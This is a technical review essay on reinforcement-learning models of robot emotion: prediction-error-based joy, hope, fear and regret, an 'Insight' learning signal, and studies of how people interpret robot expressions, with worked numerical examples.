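In a third test, the agent played a version of Pac-Man in which it had to reach a pellet before a ghost caught it. When a ghost was somewhere below it in a corridor, the ε-greedy agent was most afraid at the bottom, where the ghost had to be very close, which makes intuitive sense. Moerland and colleagues expected hope to increase towards the pellet, but it was low right beside the pellet, where the agent was almost certain of success. Hope peaked just before the corners, where the agent was about to find out whether a ghost was waiting. The researchers took these "unexpected results" as further evidence that the signals are plausible.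 Their explanation is a convincing account of how the formula behaves. But if expected and unexpected patterns both count in favour of a signal, the test cannot be used to tell a good emotion label from a bad one. People who expect hope to increase towards the pellet, as the researchers did, will also misread the agent's hope.

Looking ahead identifies a particular future state, so the robot can say that it is afraid of slipping off the edge or hopeful about getting round the corner. Value-based hope and fear don't allow this. Moerland and colleagues argue that anticipatory emotions make sense to people only if the robot can give this explanation, in which case a facial expression alone would not be enough.

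Dai and Broekens followed the cliff simulations with an experimental study, *Simulating Fear as Anticipation of Temporal Differences* (2021). A more recent proposal redefines hope and fear as degrees of certainty.

### Disappointment, relief and regret

Broekens's theory also covers emotions about how an earlier expectation turned out. Disappointment is a negative prediction error that corrects an earlier hope, and relief is a positive one that corrects an earlier fear. His example of disappointment is a lottery ticket on which only the last number is wrong.

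Suppose a lottery ticket wins 1,000 if three digits match, each with a probability of one in ten. The ticket is worth 1 at first, 10 after one match and 100 after two. If the first two digits match and the last does not, the player's prediction errors are +9, +90 and −100. These add up to −1, because the player has lost only a ticket that was worth 1 at first. The final distress is so large because the matches that caused the earlier joy also raised the estimate to 100. A robot that expresses its prediction errors as joy and distress would show the same drop. To show disappointment as distinct from distress, it would also have to remember what it had anticipated.

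Broekens and Dai (2019), in *A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret*, added regret to the theory. Regret concerns a choice, so a signal for it has to compare the action taken with one that the robot could have taken instead. One simple way to compute it is to subtract the corrected value of the chosen action from the value of the best alternative:

Regret = max Q(s, b) − Q(s, a), if this is positive

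Here a is the action taken, and the maximum runs over the other actions b. Suppose a robot looking for a cup values the left drawer at 0.6 and the right one at 0.5. It opens the left drawer and finds nothing. The error is −0.6, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value of the left drawer falls to 0.3. The value of the right drawer is now higher by 0.2, which is the robot's regret. If the right drawer had been worth only 0.1, the robot would have had the same distress but no regret. The difference could be useful to a teacher, because regret would indicate that the robot now prefers another action, while distress indicates only that the last action went worse than estimated.

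### Do the labels fit?

In *Reinforcement Learning Models of Emotion* (2017), Broekens himself raised the problem that calling a number joy does not make it joy, and he listed some indirect evidence for the label. Prediction errors correlate with dopamine signals in the brain, which correlate with euphoria. People also enjoy a joke less when they hear it again, just as prediction errors shrink with repetition. He left open whether joy therefore equals the prediction error.

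The evidence is weak. Two quantities that both correlate with dopamine need not correlate with each other. Many reactions fade with repetition, including surprise, which is not an emotion in the theory. Jokes are also a poor example, since Broekens wrote a year later that the theory has no clear explanation for humour.

In his 2018 paper, he proposed three tests for labeling a signal as an emotion: it should be consistent with psychological theory, reproduce general patterns of emotion in simulations, and match emotion intensities measured in experiments. He considered the first two done and left the third to future work.

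Jacobs and colleagues applied the second test to a simulated agent that collected rewards in a maze, comparing its signals with findings about people and animals. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, as they do in infants. Joy weakened when the agent received the same reward again and again (habituation), and fear faded over time (extinction). More randomness in the task made joy and distress more intense. They could not confirm the prediction that lower expectations reduce hope and make joy or distress stronger.

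Some of these matches follow directly from the formulas. If all values start at zero, a value can change only after an error has occurred, so joy or distress has to come before hope or fear. Errors shrink under a constant reward because the learning rule is designed to reduce them. A formula that multiplies joy by unexpectedness will produce more joy in a more random world. The failed prediction is more informative because it shows that the simulations could contradict the theory.

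Extinction works in a similar way under the newer definition. Suppose an agent slips once in its first ten steps on a mountain path, then takes ninety steps without slipping. Its estimate of the danger falls from 10% to 1%, and its fear falls roughly in proportion. People also lose their fear on a long walk, but the speed of the agent's decline comes from how it counts slips. Researchers would need the measurements required for the third test to find out whether that speed matches the decline of human fear.

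Even a perfect match with the psychological literature would show only that the signal behaves like an emotion, not that people who see it understand the robot better. In the simulations, the researchers who compared the curves with this literature knew what each curve meant. Many of the benchmark tests Broekens proposed also concern how signals rise and fall, although he wanted tasks that measure benefits to people too.

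Models still define the same emotions differently. Moerland and colleagues found models in which joy comes from high energy, reaching a goal, an increase in well-being or a positive prediction error. In other models, fear comes from pain, a combination of pain and novelty, or the worst value a state has ever had. Each definition may be defensible in its own robot, but a person who meets several robots has no way to tell which definition a frightened face is based on.

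#### Joy that ends when the task is mastered

A positive prediction error means that things are going better than the learner had estimated, so it is closer to pleasant surprise than to joy, which suggests only that things are going well. A beginner that fails nine times out of ten can therefore show strong joy at its one success, while an expert that succeeds every time shows none. People can enjoy a dinner that is exactly as good as they expected, so an owner might conclude that the expert robot has lost interest in its work or that something is wrong with it.

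Broekens and Chetouani share the doubt about joy but do not propose another expression. A plainer label such as "better than estimated" would be accurate and would keep the owner from making this mistake, but it would lose the proposal's main advantage, which is that people already know how to read a happy face.

#### Distress that fades as failures mount

Broekens and Chetouani suggest that a robot with continued negative errors should perhaps look frustrated rather than distressed. The problem is worse than they describe, because the robot's distress fades with repeated failure, while people's frustration tends to grow. In the corridor, the missing reward produces errors of −0.875, −0.438, −0.219 and −0.109 at the exit on four successive runs. Each failure lowers the estimate, so the next error is smaller. By the tenth failure, when a teacher most needs to step in, the robot shows almost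 no distress.

A frustration signal therefore needs some memory of past failures. Several models in the survey compute a general positive or negative mood by comparing recent rewards with the long-term average. The same comparison would not make a robot that has always failed look frustrated either, because its long-term average is low too. Other researchers have derived frustration from a lack of progress towards a goal, which requires the robot to know its goal and how far away it is. Judging progress in this way is an appraisal, which the basic learning rule does not provide.

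In 2024, Zhang, Hilpert, Broekens and Jokinen published a model that combines appraisal with reinforcement learning to predict the emotions of people using a computer, including boredom and irritation. Neither emotion is simply a positive or negative prediction error. A task can be boring because it holds no more surprises, but a model based only on prediction errors would show no emotion then, just as it would after mastery. Appraisals such as control or progress could help a robot express these differences. However, designers would again have to decide how to compute each appraisal, which the use of prediction errors was meant to avoid.

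## Signals of certainty and of how much is being learned

The robot that looked for a cup in an empty drawer would show distress. Its owner could tell that the drawer was worse than estimated, but not whether the estimate came from one earlier try or from a thousand. The owner also couldn't tell how much the robot had learned. The drawer's value fell from 0.6 to 0.3 with a learning rate of 0.5. With a rate of 0.01, it would have fallen only to 0.594, but the robot would have shown the same distress.

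A display could therefore express three things about the same event: whether it went better or worse than estimated, how certain the estimate is, and how much the robot is learning. Joy and distress express only the first. Researchers have built other signals for certainty and the amount of learning, also computed from prediction errors.

### Hope and fear as degrees of certainty

In *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours*, Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues (2022) had a humanoid robot learn a small version of the board game Mastermind. A person chooses a secret code of two balls, each in one of three colours. The robot guesses by pointing to balls, and the person rates the guess with a whole number from −3 to 3. The robot then shows joy or sadness, which depends only on the ratings, whereas the hope or fear it shows while pointing depends on its learning.

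Here Angelopoulos and colleagues deliberately depart from Broekens and Chetouani. Hope and fear in their robot are degrees of certainty about an action, not anticipated prediction errors. To choose between them, the program compares the action's value after an update, Q′, with its value before:

D = |Q′(s, a) − Q(s, a)| / |Q(s, a)|

If the value has changed by at most 10 percent, the robot shows hope, and otherwise it shows fear. The strength depends on how much the prediction error differs from the previous one:

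ΔTD = |TD′ − TD| / |TD|

| ΔTD | Value changed by at most 10 percent | Value changed by more |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | strong hope | weak fear |
| 0.25 to below 0.5 | medium hope | medium fear |
| 0.5 or more | weak hope | strong fear |

These rules conflict with the TDRL theory. Once learning has converged, a robot built on that theory expresses no emotion, because it has no prediction errors and anticipates none, whereas the Mastermind robot is supposed to show its strongest hope. Early in learning, a result much better than estimated produces joy under the TDRL theory but counts as a reason for fear under the 10 percent rule.

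A robot that looks confident once it has mastered a task is probably easier to understand than one whose face goes blank. But the rule does not depend on whether the settled value is good or bad. If a move has earned −3 every time, its value stops changing near −3, and the robot shows strong hope whenever it makes that move. "Sure" and "unsure" would describe the signal better than "hope" and "fear".

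The signal can also show certainty too early. Suppose the final move of a guess has a value of 1, the person always rates it 3, and the learning rate is 0.1. The value rises to 1.2, 1.38, 1.54 and 1.69, which are changes of 20, 15, 12 and 9 percent. Each error is a tenth smaller than the one before, so ΔTD stays at 0.1. The robot goes straight from weak fear to strong hope when its value is only a little more than half the correct value. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value rises to 2, 2.5 and 2.75, but ΔTD stays at 0.5, so the robot shows only weak hope even though its value is much closer to correct.

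Showing certainty doesn't help the owner at the junction either. A robot exploring a turn it knows to be worse and a robot following wrong values may both have stopped revising their estimates, and both would then show strong hope.

### Insight

Hilpert and colleagues designed a signal called Insight for people who take exploration or failure as a sign that a robot isn't learning. It is a moving average of the size of the prediction errors over the last N steps:

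Insight(t) = (1/N) · Σ |δ(t − i)|, for i = 1 to N

Here δ is the prediction error. The formula ignores its sign because a disappointment can change a value as much as a pleasant surprise. Averaging makes the signal last long enough for people to notice. For example, with a window of five steps, a single error of 1 among zeros gives an Insight of 0.2 for five steps.

The researchers set five criteria for the signal. It should address a misunderstanding that people actually have (relevance) and correspond to something they grasp intuitively (interpretability), in this case the "Aha!" moment when someone suddenly sees a solution. It should also reflect a real process in the learner (faithfulness), work for both short and long stretches of learning (scalability), and use only standard parts of reinforcement learning, so that it suits many robots (generalizability).

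They then simulated the cleaning robot from their earlier study. It moved on an 8-by-8 grid and received 0.5 for each patch of dirt, 1 for reaching the exit and −1 for breaking a vase. It had a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.95 and an initial exploration rate ε of 0.1. They calculated insight over a window of five steps and ran 300 episodes with each of five random seeds.

Insight reached its highest peaks in the first 2,400 steps, before the robot visibly collected reward faster. From about step 2,500 the reward rate stayed level, but Insight continued to rise and fall in waves that slowly shrank. On routes that no longer changed from run to run, the peak moved from the exit back towards the start, much as joy did in the three-cell corridor. Among the types of event the researchers compared, average Insight was highest at the vases.

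The early peaks are expected, because a learner that starts without knowledge has to make errors before its values can improve. The timing could still be useful to an owner. A robot that keeps failing while Insight is high may need only more time, and a robot whose behaviour has settled may still be learning. Hilpert and colleagues propose that once Insight has dropped, more teaching is of little use if the behaviour is good, but the robot needs instruction if the behaviour is bad. This rule would help with the robot whose distress fades as it keeps failing, because the teacher would take the low signal together with the failures as a sign that the robot needs help.

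The researchers did not test the signal with people, so they leave open whether teachers would understand it and whether it would change how they teach. People also could not work out the rule for teachers from an "Aha!" expression alone. They would have to know what it means when the expression stops, and they might be puzzled by a robot that makes the expression whenever it breaks a vase.

### A reward decided by a coin flip

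In the simulated room, the same event always gave the same reward. The signal is much harder to interpret when rewards depend on chance. Suppose a robot pulls a lever that gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, after which the run ends. The average reward is 0, so a robot that starts with a value of 0 has nothing to learn, yet its first pull produces an error of 1 or −1. If the reward is 1, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the value to 0.1, and the next error is either 0.9 or −1.1. The average size of the error is still 1, as it is for any value between −1 and 1. Insight is therefore about as high after a thousand pulls as after the first few, and the robot seems to be learning all the time.

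Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, pointed out that the average size of the errors does not fall to zero in a random world, even when the errors themselves average zero. In their grid world, an ordinary step earned −1, while a step out of a "slippery" cell earned a random amount between −12 and 10, which also averages −1. A running average of the absolute errors clearly showed where the slippery patches were. Gehring and Precup took a high average as a sign that a place was unpredictable and programmed the agent to prefer places where it was low. *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization* (2025) does the opposite and rewards an exploring agent for large absolute errors. Insight uses almost the same quantity, so a high reading may mean that the robot is learning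 or that it is in a place where outcomes depend on chance.

Human teachers can have the same effect as the lever. If someone praises a robot with a reward of 1 for putting a cup away but forgets half the time, the value settles around 0.5. The errors then average 0.5 in size for as long as the praise stays irregular, so a teacher who waits for Insight to drop before stopping would never stop.

The 10 percent rule has a different problem with random rewards. At the lever, the value stays close to zero, so almost every update changes it by more than 10 percent, and the robot shows fear nearly all the time. If the lever gave rewards of 9 or 11 instead, the risk would be the same, but each update would change a value near 10 by about 1 percent, and the robot would show hope.

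The three kinds of signal compare as follows.

| Situation | Joy and distress | Hope and fear as certainty | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result much better than estimated | joy | fear | high |
| Result much worse than estimated | distress | fear | high |
| Task fully mastered | nothing | strong hope | near zero |
| Steady failure, correctly estimated | nothing | strong hope | near zero |
| Lever with 1 or −1, after many pulls | joy and distress at random | mostly fear | high |

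Hilpert and colleagues use SARSA's definition of δ, although their simulated robot learned by Q-learning. A display that followed the printed formula would react to exploratory moves even when every value was already correct.

### The "trauma" at the vases

Late in training, Insight had faded almost everywhere in the simulated room except around the vases. Hilpert and colleagues call this a "trauma" pattern, though they warn against taking the word literally. In their interpretation, the robot never gets used to its rare encounters with the vases and remembers them as far worse than the good ones.

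A simpler explanation is that a robot learns slowly about places it seldom visits. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error at a repeated event shrinks by a tenth each time. If the robot reaches the exit by the same last step 300 times but hits a vase in the same way only five times, the average size of the error, counting only the reward of 1 or −1, is 0.03 at the exit and 0.82 at the vase. The robot has no special sensitivity to punishment, since a reward of 1 received only five times would also produce an average of 0.82. The researchers also explain that because the robot avoids the vases, the signal cannot decay. They could test for any further effect by making the robot enter the vases and the exit equally often.

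The word "trauma" may even mislead people. A traumatised person expects harm and often overestimates it, whereas this robot still underestimates the damage after five collisions. It values the move into the vase at about −0.41, when the true value is −1, so the next collision produces a large error.

Hilpert and colleagues suggest that a trauma spike could explain why a robot avoids an empty corner where an obstacle once stood. But Insight covers only the last few steps, and a robot that stays away from the corner makes no errors there. Its owner would see nothing unusual on the display, so they would need a record of where the earlier errors occurred to explain the avoidance.

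### What curiosity research offers

Designers of curious agents have dealt with similar problems since the early 1990s. They reward an agent for finding things it can learn about, so they need to measure learning. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the original method rewarded prediction errors directly, and agents soon sought out anything random. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) demonstrated this in a virtual maze, where agents learned far more slowly after the addition of a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Those agents tried to predict what they would see, whereas Insight uses errors about reward, so a television would affect Insight only if the robot's estimates of reward depended on the picture. Both kinds of error mix uncertainty from a lack of knowledge, which more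 experience can reduce, with uncertainty from irreducible randomness in the world, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) separates the two.

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, compared 14 measures and distinguished those based on surprise, on learning progress and on the amount of learning. Surprise measures use the size of the error, as Insight does. Progress measures look at whether predictions improve. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) gives a common formula:

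Progress = log p(observation | model after the update) − log p(observation | model before the update)

Simpler progress measures are based on whether errors are shrinking. At the lever, the errors do not shrink on average, so such a measure would correctly stay near zero. But in the three-cell corridor, the errors in the first cell grow for several runs as the reward's value spreads back from the exit. A display based on shrinking errors would show the robot getting worse just as it learned that the first cell leads to a reward. Linke and colleagues also found that measures that count only improvement can work poorly when what is being learned keeps changing, as it does in most homes.

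Measures of the amount of learning show how far the estimates move, whether or not the errors shrink. With a fixed learning rate, these measures would also stay high at the lever. Linke and colleagues solved this problem by changing the learner to use Autostep, a method that lowers the learning rate for a prediction when its errors keep switching between positive and negative, and leaves the rate high when they mostly have the same sign. They tested it on a set of predictions, some about pure noise and others about a slowly drifting number. Simple measures of change were the most reliable when combined with such learners.

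A version of Insight could use the same idea by averaging the actual changes in value and letting the learning rate adapt. At the lever, wins and losses would alternate irregularly, so the learning rate would fall and the display would fade. In the corridor, the errors in each cell have the same sign while the reward's value spreads, so the display would stay active. This version would also distinguish the empty drawer that lowers a value by 0.3 from the one that lowers it by 0.006.

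Large neural networks have no separate learning rate for each drawer or corridor. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) measure whether a new example pushes the network's parameters in directions that have persisted over recent examples. Random pushes tend to cancel out instead of adding up. In one experiment, an agent could choose between groups of images in which 0, 50, 67 or 75 percent of the labels were noise. An agent guided by prediction error spent most of its training on the noisiest group, while one guided by the new measure spread its training almost evenly. Blad and colleagues caution that parameters can keep changing in a consistent direction without the agent getting any better at its task. They developed the measure to guide exploration, so an owner might still misread it as a sign that performance will improve.

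### Do today's robots have values to display?

These signals all need an estimate that the robot keeps revising, and many current robots don't estimate reward. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes behaviour cloning, the simplest way to train a robot, in which the robot learns to reproduce the action that a person demonstrated in each recorded situation. This involves no reward, so it provides no value or prediction error from which to compute joy or Insight. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025) reported that large general-purpose robot models still relied mainly on demonstrations.

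The company's own model was an exception. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, trained it with demonstrations, human corrections and rewards to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. On some of the hardest tasks, learning from rewards more than doubled successes per hour. A separate network with 670 million parameters estimated how many steps remained until success. This value function rose when the robot made progress and fell when it made a mistake.

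A designer could compute joy and distress from this network. Each step earns a reward of −1, and the researchers use no discounting, so a shirt that needs 40 more steps has a value of −40 before rescaling. If the next step goes as estimated, the value rises to −39 and the error is −1 − 39 + 40 = 0. If the robot drops the shirt and the value falls to −60, the error is −1 − 60 + 40 = −21, and the robot would show distress.

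But this distress would show how the current attempt is going, not how the learning is going. Amin and colleagues retrain both networks only after collecting a batch of attempts, so neither network changes while the robot folds. They also fit the value function to the results of whole attempts, not to prediction errors. Insight would rise after the robot dropped the shirt, even though the robot had not yet learned anything from dropping it.

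The robot doesn't need the value function to act, either. During training, the model sees a label that marks each action as better or worse than a threshold, and in use it always receives the "better" label. *Value as Memory* (2026) describes a similar method. A manufacturer who wanted an emotional display would therefore have to keep running the value function as a second network just for the display.

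Other systems do learn while they work. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a small actor and critic update hundreds of times per second on the robot itself. After training on 15 minutes of robot data, the system plugged in an Ethernet cable faster than any human demonstration in half its attempts. The robot's value estimate changes as people watch, but many updates concern events from minutes earlier because the robot also trains on stored attempts. A display would therefore have to use only the errors from the current movement. It would also be limited to the most delicate part of a task, the only part where Physical Intelligence uses this kind of learning.

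Some recent critics could provide a better certainty signal than the 10 percent rule. *OVOGO* (2026) trains a critic whose five members together produce ten estimates of an action's value, and it uses the same design for real robots. If the estimates differ widely, the robot probably lacks experience with the action. At the lever, the estimates could all settle near zero, which would correctly show that the robot has learned the average even though it can't predict the next pull.

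A display can't be more accurate than the value it is based on. *WCM* (2026) reports that critics for robot models mostly use a single camera image, which often contains too little information for an accurate estimate. A robot might look pleased with its progress because its critic has no record of a mistake that is no longer in view.

Critics could also become less common. According to *Le Critique* (2026), developers of language models have largely moved to reinforcement learning without a critic, which compares several answers to the same question. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation followed by reinforcement learning in simulation. If that happens, a household robot will do most of its trial and error before it reaches its owner.

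## Turning a signal into a display that people can read

The signals a robot produces as it learns are numbers. To turn a prediction error of 0.3 into a smile, a designer has to decide the smallest error the robot will show, which emotion goes with each range of errors, whether the smile has several strengths, and how fast it appears and fades. Each decision discards some information about the error that people watching the robot cannot recover from its face.

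Broekens and Chetouani settle only which facial expression to use for each emotion. They propose showing joy as joy, distress as sadness, fear as fear and hope as positive surprise. Wide eyes and an open mouth would signal anticipation in both hope and fear, and the corners of the mouth would distinguish the two. They leave open whether a robot should express everything it computes or only part of it.

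### Thresholds and scale

In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning* (Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, 2023), people taught NAO, a small humanoid robot, to turn its eyes red, green or blue on request. NAO showed joy when its prediction error was above 0.2, distress when it was below −0.2, and nothing in between, so that it would stop emoting as its learning converged. Each emotion had one pose and three phrases, and the program picked a phrase at random to avoid repetition. The display had no degrees of intensity, so an error of 0.25 looked the same as an error of 1. But "Hooray" sounds more joyful than "Nice", so a teacher could easily mistake the random choice of phrase for a difference in intensity.

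The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the size of the rewards. Suppose a robot with a learning rate of 0.5 repeats an action that ends the run and always earns 1. Its first four errors are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and it shows joy three times. If the reward were 100, it would show joy nine times, and if the reward were 0.1, it would never show joy, although the learning is the same in all three cases. A designer can avoid this by dividing each error by the size of the reward, much as Broekens did in his unpublished work with a simple face. The robot then shows joy three times whatever the reward, but people can no longer see whether it found something worth 100 or 0.1.

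For hope and fear, NAO computed an anticipated error for each of the three colours the person might ask for, and expressed only the one furthest from zero. If the errors were +0.5 for red, +0.5 for blue and −0.6 for green, it would show fear, although two of the three requests would turn out better than estimated.

### Different errors, same face

Angelopoulos, Di Martino and colleagues used finer steps in *Unveiling the Learning Curve*. Their robot, a Furhat, is a head with a projected face. It learned to move two cubes between three pillars into an arrangement that a person had chosen. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the arrangement, −0.001 for each move and −1 for running out of moves. The table shows what NAO and the Furhat would express for the same prediction error.

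| Prediction error | NAO | Furhat |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | joy | elation |
| 0.9 | joy | strong happiness or surprise |
| 0.15 | nothing | strong happiness or surprise |
| 0.01 | nothing | medium happiness or surprise |
| 0 | nothing | confidence |
| −0.01 | nothing | strong sadness or disgust |
| −0.9 | distress | strong sadness or disgust |
| −1.2 | distress | strong anger |

The two robots learned from different rewards, so their designers had reason to set different thresholds for their expressions. But someone who owned both would see one robot show joy at an error that leaves the other's expression unchanged.

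The Furhat's steps are also uneven. Medium sadness covers only errors between −0.0009 and −0.001, while strong sadness covers errors from −0.001 to −1. A harmless move with an error of −0.002 therefore produces the same face as running out of moves, where the error can be 500 times as large. Angelopoulos and colleagues link intensity to the error on a logarithmic scale because people's awareness of emotion reportedly follows Weber's law, which says that the smallest change people notice is proportional to the existing level. The ranges for positive errors roughly follow this scale, but those for negative errors do not.

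The same error can also produce two different expressions. The Furhat alternates between happiness and surprise, and between sadness and disgust, to make its behaviour less monotonous. The researchers give each emotion its own meaning, such as regret for sadness and aversion to the robot's own performance for disgust, but the program does not check which one applies. A viewer who sees sadness change to disgust may look for a change in the robot that has not happened.

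The Furhat shows confidence at an error of zero, so its face doesn't go blank once it has mastered its task. This works only if the last small errors are positive. If the robot's estimates are slightly too high, its errors approach zero from below, and it looks a little sad or disgusted while doing the task almost perfectly.

### Colour, movement and sound

Few robots have a face as flexible as the Furhat's. Löffler, Schmidt and Tscharn proposed in 2018 that simpler robots express emotion through colour, motion and sound, and Angelopoulos and colleagues used this scheme for the humanoid robot that played Mastermind. The robot showed joy by opening its posture and making a joyful sound, and sadness by hunching forward and making a discouraged sound. It pointed at a ball quickly and firmly to express hope, and hesitantly to express fear. Hesitant pointing suits the signal better than the word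 "fear" does, because the signal measures how certain the robot is, and people can see hesitation without naming an emotion.

The display of joy works less well. The person's rating R′ determines whether the robot shows joy or sadness, but the strength depends on how much the rating differs from the previous one, R:

ΔR = |R′ − R| / |R|

The robot shows weak joy or sadness if ΔR is below 0.25 and strong joy or sadness if it is 0.5 or more. ΔR measures the size of the change between ratings but not its direction. If a teacher gives the top rating of 3 twice in a row, ΔR is 0 and the robot opens its posture only slightly. If the teacher then gives a 1, ΔR is 0.67 and the robot shows its strongest joy, even though the rating fell.

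### Naming an expression and understanding it

Researchers usually test such displays by asking people which emotion they see. In *Evaluation of a Humanoid Robot's Emotional Gestures for Transparent Interaction*, Rossi, Scheunemann and colleagues (2021) asked 28 people online to rate the emotion and intention they perceived in a humanoid robot's behaviours. The behaviours combined colours, icons, movements and gestures to express the robot's internal state and its feedback during interactive learning.

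Later papers describe the outcome of the 2021 study differently. Angelopoulos and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that study's, write that it validated each behaviour. Because of its results, they also used the tablet on their robot's chest to make the emotions easier to recognise. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens call the study inconclusive about transparency. Both descriptions can be right, because a person can name an expression correctly without knowing what it stands for. Someone who sees fear in a robot's face may not know that it signals an anticipated loss of reward, let alone which loss.

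People can find it hard even to name the emotion a robot is showing. In *On The Emotional Transparency of a Non-Humanoid Social Robot*, Vigni, Rossi and colleagues showed 102 people short animations of ClassMate, a desk robot for schools with a jointed body and two eyes on a screen. Participants chose one of six emotions for each animation. When the eyes stayed white and kept a fixed shape, people recognised sadness and surprise but completely misread anger. With expressive eyes they recognised every emotion except fear, and with added sounds they identified nearly all of them.

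Manohar and Crandall, in *Programming Robots to Express Emotions*, had also found that sound helps. They asked 24 students with little or no experience to program NAO and a robot dinosaur called Pleo to express anger, happiness, sadness or surprise. Other people found it hard to identify the emotions from the movements alone, and did better with the recorded exclamations. In both studies, people picked from a short list of emotions, which makes the task easier than it would be at home, where they would have no list. *An Approach to Elicit Human-Understandable Robot Expressions to Support Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) obtains the expressions from people instead of leaving them to the designers.

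The difficulty of recognizing fear matters for the TDRL theory because fear is one of its four basic signals. Broekens and Chetouani expected no confusion between fear and surprise because their theory does not count neutral surprise as an emotion, but people looking at the robot do not know which emotions the theory leaves out. ClassMate's viewers confused fear with other negative emotions. An owner who mistakes a robot's fear for sadness will correctly conclude that something is bad, but will look for something that has already gone wrong instead of preventing what the robot anticipates.

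### Reasoning back from a face to its cause

People do more with an expression than name it. de Melo, Carnevale and colleagues, in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, studied how they use it to work out what someone else wants. The researchers proposed that observers run the process described by appraisal theory backwards, which they call reverse appraisal:

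Appraisal: event + mental state → emotion

Reverse appraisal: event + emotion → mental state

They tested the idea with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the first experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds against a virtual character that began by defecting and then copied their previous choice. For half of them, the character showed joy when both had cooperated and regret when it had exploited the participant by defecting while they cooperated. For the others, it showed joy after exploiting them and regret after mutual cooperation. People cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first character but in 24% with the second, although both used the same strategy and faces.

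In the second experiment, 926 people imagined playing one round and saw the character react with a facial expression, a sentence such as "I like this outcome", both or neither. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was to cooperate next time. After mutual cooperation, the average rating was 3.70 without a reaction, 4.93 with a joyful face and 4.68 with the sentence. After the character had exploited them, its joy made no difference to the ratings, perhaps because its choice had already revealed what it wanted.

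A fourth experiment with 1,256 people tested each of five expressions with each of the game's four outcomes. The expression by itself had no significant effect on how much cooperation people expected, but its effect varied significantly with the outcome. Statistical analyses suggested that the expressions often influenced expectations by changing what people believed about the character's judgement, such as whether it liked the outcome and whom it blamed. A robot that can speak may not need a face to explain itself if a sentence about that judgement works about as well as a facial expression.

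Later work models this reasoning mathematically. *A Bayesian Model of Mind Reading from Decisions and Emotions* (Terada, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) models how people combine a player's choices and expressions to infer how much that player cares about others. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models the forward direction, in which observers predict an emotion from an event. The model infers what a game-show contestant wants and believes from the contestant's choice, compares the outcome with those wants and beliefs, and predicts the strength of 20 emotions.

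Prediction errors play a part in this everyday reasoning, which supports Broekens and Chetouani. Houlihan and colleagues describe a study by Ong and others in which people judged how lottery players would feel. Three quantities explained their judgments well: the amount won, the prediction error and the size of the error regardless of its sign. But a robot that expresses only its prediction error leaves out the amount won.

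The same paper reports a finding by Wu and colleagues that casts doubt on the proposed face for hope, positive surprise. Observers take a smile to mean that a person wanted the outcome, and wide eyes to mean that the person did not expect it. Positive surprise combines the two, so it suggests that something good and unexpected has just happened, which is how the TDRL theory defines joy. An owner who sees this face on a robot setting off for a drink might well think the robot has just found something good.

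### What the observer has to know

Participants in the prisoner's dilemma experiments knew the rules and the outcome of the round. When people don't know the outcome, they are bad at inferring it, even from human faces. In *Reasoning about the antecedents of emotions* (Houlihan, Ong and colleagues, 2022), 93 people watched silent five-second clips of contestants on a British game show learning one of four outcomes: they had shared a jackpot, taken it all, lost it to the other player, or won nothing because both players had tried to steal it. Viewers knew the rules and the size of the jackpot, but they named the right outcome in only 36.6% of the clips, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When both players had tried to steal, viewers were right only 15.9% of the time and mostly believed that the players had shared the money. Their accuracy on these clips was even lower when they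 felt sure.

The researchers explained these errors with a model in which viewers compare the emotions they see with those they would expect after each outcome:

P(outcome | expression) = Σ P(outcome | emotion) · P(emotion | expression)

The sum runs over the possible emotions. The second factor is recognition, which the tests with ClassMate measured. The first factor depends on the viewer's theory of what causes emotions, and that theory can be badly wrong for a learning robot.

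Suppose an owner in the next room believes that a robot completes half its deliveries and cheers after 80% of its successes and 10% of its failures. If the owner hears nothing, they should put the chance of success at 0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. But a robot that cheers only at positive prediction errors stops cheering once it has mastered the task, so the delivery has almost certainly succeeded. The owner reaches the wrong conclusion despite recognising the display and calculating correctly.

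An observer can use a robot's expression to infer one thing they don't know about its situation if they know the rest. An owner who knows that the robot is supposed to fetch a cup, and sees it smile on finding one, can infer that it had not fully expected to find it. If the owner doesn't know whether the robot is fetching or exploring, the same smile could mean that it has found what it was sent for or that it has learned something new.

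The observer also has to connect the expression with the right event. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, Matarese and others built a robot whose face expressed how certain it was, but people took its expressions as reactions to the feedback they had just given, which made the robot less transparent. The Mastermind robot therefore had separate displays for its certainty and for its response to the teacher. One version of NAO also named the event, adding "I am hoping for red!" or another colour to its display of hope, but this did not explain why it hoped for that colour.

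### When to smile, and for how long

People judge which event an expression refers to largely by when the expression appears. Broekens and Chetouani point out that human expressions start with a delay, build up, hold and fade, and that nobody has worked out how to turn prediction errors into a sequence that looks natural.

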